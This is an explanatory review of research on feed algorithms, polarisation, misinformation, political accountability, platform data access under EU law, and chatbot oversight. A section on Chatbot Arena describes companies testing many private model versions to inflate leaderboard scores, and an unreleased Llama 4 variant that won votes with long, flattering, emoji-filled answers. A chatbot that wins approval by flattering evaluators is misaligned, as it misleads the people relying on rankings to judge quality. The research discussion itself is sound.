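Pariser's argument is about feeds narrowing, whereas these experiments broadened them or removed the ranking. Naijia Liu and colleagues tested narrower feeds in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos on political subjects such as gun control. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people chose what to watch from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted towards one side.

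The slanted recommendations had little consistent effect on people's opinions. This is good evidence against the idea that watching a few one-sided videos in an evening draws an ordinary viewer towards extreme views. It is weaker evidence about someone who watches such videos every night for a year. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that academic experiments cannot feasibly detect very small effects.

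### Moving hostile posts on X

A feed may do more harm by showing hostile posts than by showing too many posts from one side. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded.

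A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as harmful if it had at least four of them. Before the experiment, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw. For a week, the researchers pushed these posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut the number those participants saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, they inserted extra ones at random places in other participants' feeds, which raised the number by 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

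Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer harmful posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans have taken about three years to become that much colder towards the other party. But the margins of error are nearly as large as the effects. The researchers also surveyed people the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

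When the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that had not occurred. Northeastern University quotes one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, saying that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". The 74.2% includes people whose feeds stayed the same, so it doesn't show exactly how many missed a real change. But the result fits Pariser's claim that people cannot see this kind of selection happening.

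Reducing hostility may help accountability even if people learn nothing from it. A voter who detests the other party may keep a corrupt mayor in office because the only alternative seems worse. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found in 2020 that few Americans would abandon their party's candidate for behaving undemocratically. A two-degree increase in warmth toward the other party is unlikely to make them much more willing to do so, and Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether it changed anyone's vote.

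### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had designed themselves, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the one X used in the summer of 2023. At the time, X users could choose between the default feed, which the algorithm selected, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks.

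About a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

| | Kept chronological | Switched to algorithm | Kept algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
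| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on moved towards conservative opinions on current events, while people who switched it off hardly changed. Switching it on or off had no significant effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation.

The likely reason is that the algorithm showed people accounts that they followed and kept following. Posts from conservatives were about 20% more common in the algorithm's feed than in the chronological one, and some people who saw them followed the activists who wrote them. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds these people would have seen with the algorithm off contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may already follow such accounts, so turning it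 off doesn't remove their posts from the feed.

A different explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were unusual. They were slightly older and more likely to have degrees. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they read. Researchers could rule this out by assigning new users to one feed or the other when they open an account.

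The question about the investigations into Trump is the most relevant to accountability in these experiments, because it tested whether people accept an attempt to hold a politician to account. The algorithm increased opposition to the investigations by more than 5 percentage points among people who switched it on, though perhaps by as little as 1 given the margin of error. This doesn't show that the algorithm misled anyone, since a well-informed person could also have opposed the investigations.

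X's algorithm also showed people much less news. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic feed. An earlier comparison, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also found that the algorithm reduced the amount of news, but suggested that it might make the remaining news more politically moderate. The algorithm could do this while still promoting political posts, because many of the political posts it promoted came from activists rather than news organisations.

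The conservative lean existed before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. For years, Twitter had kept a random group that included nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, published in 2021, used this group for comparison and found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries it covered.

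### How null and positive results can both be right

Some of these experiments found political effects and others did not, but they changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by a third, but this only reduced uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from feeds that started with far more of them. If the harm comes from hostile posts rather than like-minded ones, Nyhan and colleagues barely reduced its cause.

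This cannot be the whole explanation, because Guess and colleagues' chronological feed halved the number of uncivil posts and did not reduce polarisation. That feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, which might have cancelled some of the benefit. Or Facebook may have had too few uncivil posts for halving them to make much difference.

It also matters whether a ranking is turned on or off. Guess and colleagues turned a ranking off for people who were used to it, and doing the same on X had no political effect either. Researchers have not yet randomly turned Facebook's ranking on for people who had never used it.

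Some opinions also change more easily than others. People who have voted for one party for thirty years rarely switch in seven weeks, but many had no settled view in 2023 of a new criminal investigation or a war abroad. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on these less settled opinions but none on party loyalty. An experiment that measures only views of parties could miss a change in what people think of a particular scandal.

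Finally, these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of Americans. If every feed changed at once, politicians might stop writing posts designed to provoke. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if all users had a chronological feed. It estimates that, on average, each user would repost 1.5 fewer posts and spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed, but in about a third of months they would repost more. The model covers reposts but not opinions, so the political effect of changing everyone's feed is still unknown.

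Together, the experiments are poor evidence for Pariser's claim that people are cut off from opposing views. They are better evidence that a ranking can slightly increase hostility, and that it can affect opinions on current events by leading people to follow different accounts.

### What people learn from social media

Feeds also tell people things they would not otherwise know. In the 2018 experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks knew less about the news than people who kept using it. Their political views also became less polarised, though their feelings about the other party did not clearly change.

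Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, repeated the test with the large group of users whose moods they had also studied. Leaving Facebook for six weeks had no significant effect on people's overall political knowledge. A closer analysis suggested that those who left knew less about general news but may also have believed fewer false stories. Leaving had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or whether people considered the election legitimate.

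Another experiment in the same project removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and Iyer reports that they ended up knowing less about the news. People who stop seeing reshared posts see fewer invented scandals but may also miss reports of real ones, which could make it easier for politicians to avoid accountability.

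### Who sees false stories

Misinformation could weaken accountability even without filter bubbles, if enough people believed it. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated among a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it. They also think critics exaggerate how much algorithms are responsible for this exposure and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarisation.

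Nir Grinberg and colleagues found in 2019 that 1% of the American voters they followed on Twitter during the 2016 election accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. Most of this 1% probably had firm political views already. If so, a false story about a candidate they disliked would seldom have changed their vote, though it might have made them angrier.

A small group can still have a large effect. The roughly 2,000 people who entered the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 were fewer than one in 100,000 American adults. A few hundred people who send threats can drive election officials out of their jobs, and a small number of committed voters can decide a party's nominee. The average person's exposure is therefore a poor measure of harms of this kind. Nyhan and colleagues make a similar point about one-sided feeds, noting that even a minority of Facebook's users is a very large number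 of people.

False beliefs can also be common even when exposure to false websites is low. In repeated Monmouth University polls, around 30% of Americans said Joe Biden had won in 2020 only because of fraud. Most of them can't have belonged to a narrow fringe of fake-news readers, but they could have heard the claim from Trump himself, television or friends.

Counting only false stories can also miss accurate ones that mislead. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 how much posts on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against Covid-19. Unflagged posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines, including some from mainstream newspapers, had 46 times the effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. An individual flagged post was more harmful, but far more people saw the unflagged ones. Similarly, a newspaper could print only true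 statements about a mayor and still leave its readers with a false idea of her record.

Correcting a false belief does not always change what people do. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and colleagues showed people fact-checks of Trump's statements during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but did not lower their opinion of him. So even if researchers showed that misinformation leaves many people with false beliefs, they would still have to show that better information would have changed how those people acted.

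### Calling a true scandal fake

Politicians can benefit from misinformation that most people never see. Once voters know that fake stories exist, a politician caught in a real scandal can claim that the story is fake. Legal scholars named this benefit the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling true reports misinformation, using five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the report misinformation. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both versions raised support for the politician, and both worked better than apologising or saying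 nothing.

The claims had little effect when participants saw a video of the scandal instead of reading about it. But the researchers collected their data before convincing AI-generated video became common, and voters may now find it more plausible that a real video is fake. Repeating the experiment would test this. Participants also read the accusation and the denial within minutes of each other. In a real scandal, reporters would go on publishing evidence for weeks, which might make the denial less convincing or give the politician more chances to repeat it.

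A company could use the same tactic by claiming that a leaked document about its product was fabricated or taken out of context. Schiff and colleagues studied only politicians, and people may be less willing to give a company the benefit of the doubt because few feel as loyal to a company as they do to a party.

### When information changes votes

Brazil provides some of the best evidence that voters punish wrongdoing when they find out about it. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the results and sent them to the media. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Because a lottery had set the timing, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

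Where auditors found two cases of corruption, publishing the results before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. In places with a local radio station, the reduction was about 11 points. Mayors whose audits found nothing wrong were also more likely to win if a local station could report it.

Voters were evidently comparing the audits with what they already believed. Suppose voters expect any mayor to divert 20% of the budget. An audit that finds 10% would improve their opinion of the mayor, even though it shows that she is corrupt. The same audit would damage a mayor whom everyone had thought honest. Publishing evidence of corruption can therefore raise a politician's support, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much corruption voters already expected.

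Press coverage can also affect politicians before they have done anything scandalous. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, James Snyder and David Strömberg (2010) used the fact that American newspapers' circulation areas match congressional districts in some places and cut across them in others. A newspaper has more reason to write about a representative when most of its readers live in that representative's district than when they are spread across five districts.

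Where the match was poor, newspapers covered the representative less and fewer voters could remember their representative's name. The representatives also did less for their constituents. They testified less often at congressional hearings and voted with their party more, and their districts received less federal money. Voters there heard less about their representatives, probably without realising it, but had no false beliefs to correct.

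A lack of news in feeds may be a more serious worry than one-sidedness. On X, the algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news organisations. If people rely on their feeds to learn what their representatives are doing, they could resemble voters in a district without a good local newspaper. But the comparison is uncertain, because much of what news organisations post on X doesn't concern users' own representatives, and users can also get news elsewhere.

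However, giving voters more information often fails to change how they vote. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) brought together trials that separate research teams had designed jointly under the name Metaketa. The teams planned seven trials in six countries, including Benin, Mexico and Uganda. Shortly before elections, researchers and local organisations told voters how their politicians had performed. The teams had agreed beforehand how to combine the results, so nobody could report only the successful trials. On average across the trials, they found no evidence that the information affected whether or how people voted.

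The campaigns differed from the Brazilian audits in ways that could explain this. The audits were official, and a radio station could tell a whole town about them at once. The campaigns mostly informed individual voters or small groups, who may not have known whether their neighbours had heard the same thing. A voter who learns privately that the mayor is corrupt may see little point in switching to a challenger nobody else supports.

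*Mass Political Information on Social Media* (2024), by José Ramón Enríquez and colleagues, reports an experiment in Mexico that tested this explanation. Before the 2018 elections, Facebook advertisements told millions of people how much money their municipal governments had misspent. The researchers randomly chose whether to target 20%, 80% or none of each municipality's voters.

Governing parties with little or no misspending gained 6 to 7 percentage points in the precincts where the advertisements ran. The gains were significantly larger where the campaign targeted 80% of voters, and they spread to untargeted precincts in the same municipality. The effect was strongest where people had closer social ties, which suggests that they had discussed what they saw. The evidence was clearer that voters rewarded good government than that they punished bad government, though the fear of losing such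 a reward also gives a party a reason to govern well.

The Mexican campaign used the same kind of targeted feed that Pariser worried about. It worked because someone paid to show many voters in the same area the same facts. An operator that ranks posts by each user's expected reactions has no particular reason to show them all the same facts, and people with different feeds may each assume they are the only ones to have read about a scandal.

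Information seems most likely to change votes when it differs from what people expected, comes from a source they trust and concerns someone they can remove from office. It also helps if they know that many others have heard it. Evidence about a feed or a chatbot often lacks several of these features. People do not vote directly on ranking formulas, and a voter who is angry about one may not know which candidate would act on it. Experts disagree about the harms, and Clarke expected this kind of ambiguity to delay a response. People who already think badly of technology companies may also learn little from another report that confirms their view.

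### Opinions about the platforms themselves

Almost none of this research measured what people think about the platforms. Participants in the feed experiments answered questions about parties, elections and wars, and the accountability studies were about mayors and members of Congress. These studies can't show whether a feed makes its users more or less likely to notice that it is harming them, or to support a rule that would change it. An operator might also have a motive to demote criticism of its own product, a motive it doesn't have for most other political news.

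Researchers could start with the 268,532 posts that Gauthier and colleagues saved from each of X's two feeds, and count how many in each criticise X or discuss how to regulate it. If the algorithmic feed contained far fewer of these posts, researchers could then test whether that changed people's opinions.

For that, researchers could use a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues built, which doesn't need the platform's permission. For three months, one random group would see extra news reports about studies of the platform's effects, both reassuring and worrying. A second group would see almost no posts on the subject, and a third would keep its ordinary feed. The researchers would then test what each group knew about the evidence, and ask whether they thought the platform was harming people and whether they supported a specific rule. They could also invite everyone to write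 to their representative, since people can support a rule in a survey and never act on it. By the standard formula, the study would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 53%.

The researchers should also compare Democrats with Republicans within each group. If the reports raised support for the rule among one party's voters and lowered it among the other's, average support might not change, even though people would find it harder to agree on a correction.

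A further experiment could follow the Mexican design and advertise the same findings to none, 20% or 80% of the adults in different towns. If representatives received more letters only from the 80% towns, that would suggest people need to know their neighbours are concerned too before they write. If people learned the facts but nobody wrote, something other than a lack of information would be stopping them.

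## Who can see what the systems do

Piccardi and colleagues could rearrange people's feeds with a browser extension, but they could not see the results of X's own experiments. Operators record what every user sees and does, test different rankings on random groups of users, and survey people about their feeds. Outsiders can check an operator's claims only if it publishes its numbers, somebody leaks them, or a law forces it to hand them over.

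### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. He said research had found that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos. He also said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

Facebook had another reason, which it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), an investigation for *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. The two reasons did not necessarily conflict. One employee said in an internal training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

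Facebook measured its success with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

A furious comment earned as many of these points as a friendly one. In the autumn of 2018, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's posts, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. The post had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each comment earned 30 points, together they counted as much as 480,000 likes.

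After the change, time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse. Only Facebook knew how many users felt this way.

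One Polish political party's social media team also told Facebook that the change had pushed it from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. These complaints are weaker evidence than an experiment, since a party that posts negative content has a reason to blame the algorithm. However, the company's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured.

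### What Facebook fixed and what it refused

Facebook used to boost posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In the spring of 2020 it removed this boost for posts about politics and health, after early tests found that doing so reduced the spread of false posts. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not want to go ahead if it significantly reduced interactions, the proxy that the change was meant to correct.

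Facebook was also slow to change its treatment of anger. From 2017 it counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five points and a like as one, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that by September 2020 Facebook had cut the angry face to zero points and the other reactions to at most two. Internal documents reportedly showed that people then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before, so the change seems to have done Facebook little harm.

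The public learned about the points and the rejected fix in the autumn of 2021, more than three and a half years after the announcement. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents and given them to journalists, Congress and the financial regulator. Facebook replied, much as Clegg had earlier that year, that political divisions existed before the site did. That reply does not address the narrower claim that the change made the feed angrier.

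Outsiders had seen some of the symptoms earlier. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report which found that divisive subjects such as abortion and guns were doing well and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Outsiders could count reactions on public posts, but they could not tell from the counts whether the ranking was responsible or people were simply angrier about the news. To find out, they would have needed to compare users with the new ranking to users without it.

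### The report Facebook held back

Facebook disputed conclusions drawn from reactions and comments, partly because these show how many people responded to a post, not how many saw it. On 18 August 2021 it published a list of the posts, links and pages that the most Americans had seen in their feeds that spring. *Facebook Reveals Most Viewed Posts To Rebut Claims It’s Rife With Disinformation* (Bond, 2021) explains that the company wanted to answer claims that inflammatory posts dominated the site. The top posts on the list were mostly harmless, such as recipes and cute animals.

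Two days later *The New York Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report for the first three months of the year and withheld it. The most viewed link in that report was a news story suggesting that a Covid-19 vaccine might have been involved in a doctor's death, according to Michigan Public (2021). Facebook said it had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" first. But according to the *Times* article, reprinted in Qatar Tribune as *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, executives' emails showed they feared the report would look bad. Facebook then released the report.

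An operator that can choose when to start publishing can pick a quarter that makes it look good. Even an accurate list of the twenty most viewed posts reveals little about a personalised feed. If a million misleading posts each reach a different thousand people, they get a billion views in total, but no single post gets enough to make the list.

The published report did help to expose a different error. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, discovered it by comparing the report with data that Facebook had given to academics. The two did not match, and Facebook then admitted that the academics' data had left out about half of its American users.

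### Two years of wrong viewing times

Facebook's figures for video advertisements contained a simpler mistake. From 2014 to 2016 it told advertisers how long people watched their videos on average:

average viewing time = total viewing time ÷ number of people who played the video

But Facebook had divided the total by only the number of people who watched for at least three seconds. Suppose four people watch for 1, 2, 4 and 9 seconds. The total is 16 seconds, so the average is 4. Facebook would have counted only two of the viewers and reported an average of 8. In general, Facebook's figure was the true average divided by the share of viewers who watched for at least three seconds.

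Facebook told an advertising agency that the figures were 60% to 80% too high, which would mean that about 56% to 63% of viewers had stayed. Advertisers later alleged that the figures were 150% to 900% too high (Meyer, 2018, *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*). By their estimate, only 10% to 40% had stayed.

Some advertisers noticed the problem because the results were implausible. Marketplace's *Facebook miscalculated video numbers for two years* (2016) describes a restaurant's advertisement with an average view of 100%, which would mean everyone had watched to the end. The faulty formula could even give an average longer than the video. If half the viewers of a ten-second advertisement left after two seconds and the rest watched it all, the formula would give an average of twelve seconds.

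In their *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2018), the advertisers alleged that several of them had reported such figures in 2015 and that a Facebook engineer had described the mistake in an internal message that July. Facebook disclosed the mistake in August 2016. The company denied hiding it and said it had told customers when it discovered the error. Facebook later paid $40 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, according to AP's *Facebook Settles Advertiser Lawsuit for $40 Million*.

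Advertisers had advantages over ordinary users. They received a number that they could check for plausibility, and some could compare it with their own sales. They had also paid for a service, and their lawsuit gave them access to about 80,000 pages of company records. A user who suspects that a feed is making her unhappy has no figure from the operator to dispute. Facebook agreed in 2017 to an outside audit of its advertising figures, but confirming that it counts minutes correctly does not show whether viewers benefited from what they watched.

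### The closing of free data tools

For years, researchers could collect public posts automatically through tools that the platforms provided. Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access. Its new prices ranged from $100 a month for a small number of tweets to tens of thousands of dollars for large quantities, more than most university departments could afford.

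Meta, Facebook's parent company, owned a tool called CrowdTangle that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting the most reactions. Journalists used it to follow false stories as they spread. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, improves on it by also showing how many people saw a post. But Meta opened the library only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, so most journalists lost access.

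Neither CrowdTangle nor Twitter's tool showed what an individual user saw or how a different ranking would have affected them, so outsiders could seldom show that the ranking had caused something harmful to spread. Without the tools, outsiders also found it harder to discover that something harmful was spreading.

### Access under EU law

The European Union has tried to replace voluntary access with a legal right. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 2023, Article 40 has let researchers ask these companies directly for public data, such as posts and like counts. Since 29 October 2025, it has also let them apply for non-public data through a national regulator.

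1. The researcher explains why the data is needed to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to children or elections. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and agree to publish their results.
2. The researcher can apply to the regulator at home, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the regulator in the country where the company is established. For most of the largest companies that country is Ireland.
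3. If that regulator accepts the application, it orders the company to supply the data.
4. The company can ask for changes, for example to protect confidential information, and the dispute may go to mediation.
5. The researcher gets access, which the regulator can later withdraw if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that no application had succeeded by mid-September, nearly eleven months after applications opened, citing a talk by Katrin Weller, who studies data access at the German research institute GESIS. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI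 and the EU*, write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to investigate Google. These accounts conflict unless Vermeulen and Lemoine mean only that the group had applied.

Applying is difficult partly because applicants have to describe data they have never seen. The law requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the catalogues published so far superficial. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform, which slows studies that compare several.

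Public data should be easier to get, but X accepted only 4.7% of requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The access it offered was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, in its first decision that a company had broken the Act.

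X did not change course immediately. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered it to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for research before the Hungarian elections. In July the Commission accepted X's revised plan, which promises free access in generous volumes, faster decisions and terms that let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, warns that nobody will know whether the plan works until researchers apply, and that X's appeal could still change what the law requires.

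In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard for researchers to get, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable results. Companies can respond to such findings before the Commission decides. When the Commission summarised its enforcement on public data in May 2026, it mentioned a fine for X and commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, but no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

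The rules for non-public data could eventually give outsiders much better evidence. They mention the results of companies' own experiments as something researchers might request, so in principle a researcher could now ask for the kind of evidence that Facebook had in the summer of 2018. But an application has to concern a risk that the law recognises, and a feed that only wastes people's time may not qualify.

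### What AI companies publish

The Commission extended these duties to a chatbot for the first time on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The company reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unclear how far the duties will apply to ordinary conversations, which may not involve a web search. The duties may therefore not cover a conversation in which a man asks ChatGPT whether he should apologise to his brother.

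For now, most figures on chatbots' effects come from the companies themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The company had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations gave similar kinds of figures for Claude. These estimates indicate how common a problem might be, but they do not show whether the chatbot left those people better or worse off, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check how the companies classified them.

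In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published results from their four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

### How companies could game a public ranking

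Outsiders often compare chatbots with public rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and withhold the scores of those that did badly. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

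Selective testing can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A company that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Companies can use the data to learn what the site's voters like, which might improve a chatbot overall or only make it better at pleasing those voters.

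LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public, that every developer could test privately, and that testing helped developers find out which version people preferred. It said it published scores only for released models, and it disputed some of the paper's figures. New votes after a release should gradually correct a lucky score, but not one that a model earned by flattering voters, because new voters would probably like the flattery too.

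Earlier that month, Meta had reached second place with an unreleased version of Llama 4 that it had adapted for conversation. LMArena then tested the version that people could download, which came 32nd. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, so anyone could see that the unreleased version had won votes with long, chatty answers full of emoji. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta had not followed the policy as LMArena understood it. The site's openness let outsiders find out how the misleading result came about, although it did not prevent it.

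### Objections to openness

Privacy is the most serious objection to giving outsiders more data. In 2018 journalists revealed that an academic had passed data on tens of millions of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than a list of likes. But averages over thousands of people pose little risk to any of them, and researchers who need individual records can work inside a secure system. Weller also noted that platforms sell some of the data they call too sensitive for researchers.

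Operators also worry that people will use published weights to game the ranking. This is a good reason to keep some details secret, such as how the software recognises spam. Keeping the weights for interactions secret does less to prevent gaming, because publishers and politicians can learn from their own results what works. Facebook did not publish its weights in 2018, but Spanish parties still discovered that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

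Competitors could learn from a company's experiments which features keep people on an app. But a company can publish the effect of a change on users without publishing its code or explaining how it made its predictions. It could also wait a few months, which would make the results less useful to competitors but not much less useful to researchers.

Companies may also stop looking for harm. Facebook attracted years of criticism for problems its own researchers had found, while a company that had never studied them would have had no findings to leak. After the 2021 disclosures, Facebook restricted which employees could read some internal discussions of these problems. When disclosure is voluntary, companies therefore benefit from knowing less. Requiring every company to measure the same few things would remove that advantage.

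### The least an outsider would need

To test whether a proxy has parted from users' interests, an outsider needs to see the proxy and a separate measure of benefit for two random groups of users. An operator could provide this without revealing anyone's data or the full ranking formula. It would have to publish:

- the main quantities it tries to raise, exactly how it calculates them, and the date of each major change
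- the average of each quantity for users with the ordinary system and for a random group that keeps an alternative for at least a year
- the same comparison for a measure of benefit that someone outside the company has chosen in advance, with separate results for groups such as teenagers
- all these results on fixed dates, whether or not they are flattering, after an independent auditor has checked them.

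Suppose a video site publishes these invented results for 20,000 people in each group.

| | Ordinary ranking | Alternative ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time per day | 53 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Said the next day that the time was well spent | 52% | 55% |

The difference of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1. The ordinary ranking gets people to watch for longer but leaves fewer of them satisfied, so by their own later judgement, the extra watch time does not reflect their interests. If the ordinary ranking increased both watch time and satisfaction, critics would have to look for a different harm. Surveys miss harms that people do not recognise, so at least one measure should not depend on users' opinions. For a feed, this could be sleep, and for a chatbot, it could be how often independent experts find its advice correct.

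In 2018, this comparison would still have understated the effect, because when Polish parties began posting more attacks, those attacks could reach users with the old ranking as well as the new one. An operator could deal with this by introducing a major change in some countries, chosen at random, several months before the others. Researchers with access to public posts could then see whether parties in those countries became more negative than parties elsewhere.

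## Whether users' own pressure changes the systems

Users can act without seeing an operator's data. They can press a button, switch to another feed, leave, or organise with others, and any of these might push an operator to change its ranking. But they have to want to, and people who know more about a system are not always more willing to act.

### Whether people who know more do more

*When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Participants rated their awareness of algorithms on Zarouali's scale, to which Chung added three statements about platforms' motives, such as increasing clicks. They then said how likely they were to respond to misinformation by warning others in a comment, sharing a correction or reporting the post.

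People who were more aware trusted social media content less (a correlation of −0.40), but they were less likely to say they would act against misinformation (−0.23). The second correlation is modest, as awareness accounts for only about 5% of the variation in willingness to act. Frequent users of social media were both less aware and more willing to act, and the link between awareness and willingness weakened when Chung adjusted for frequency of use and other differences between respondents.

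Chung also concludes that more aware people are less inclined to look for opposing views. The evidence is thin, because the simple correlation was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect appears only in a more elaborate statistical model. In that model, more aware people think they see few opposing views, and this discourages them from looking for any.

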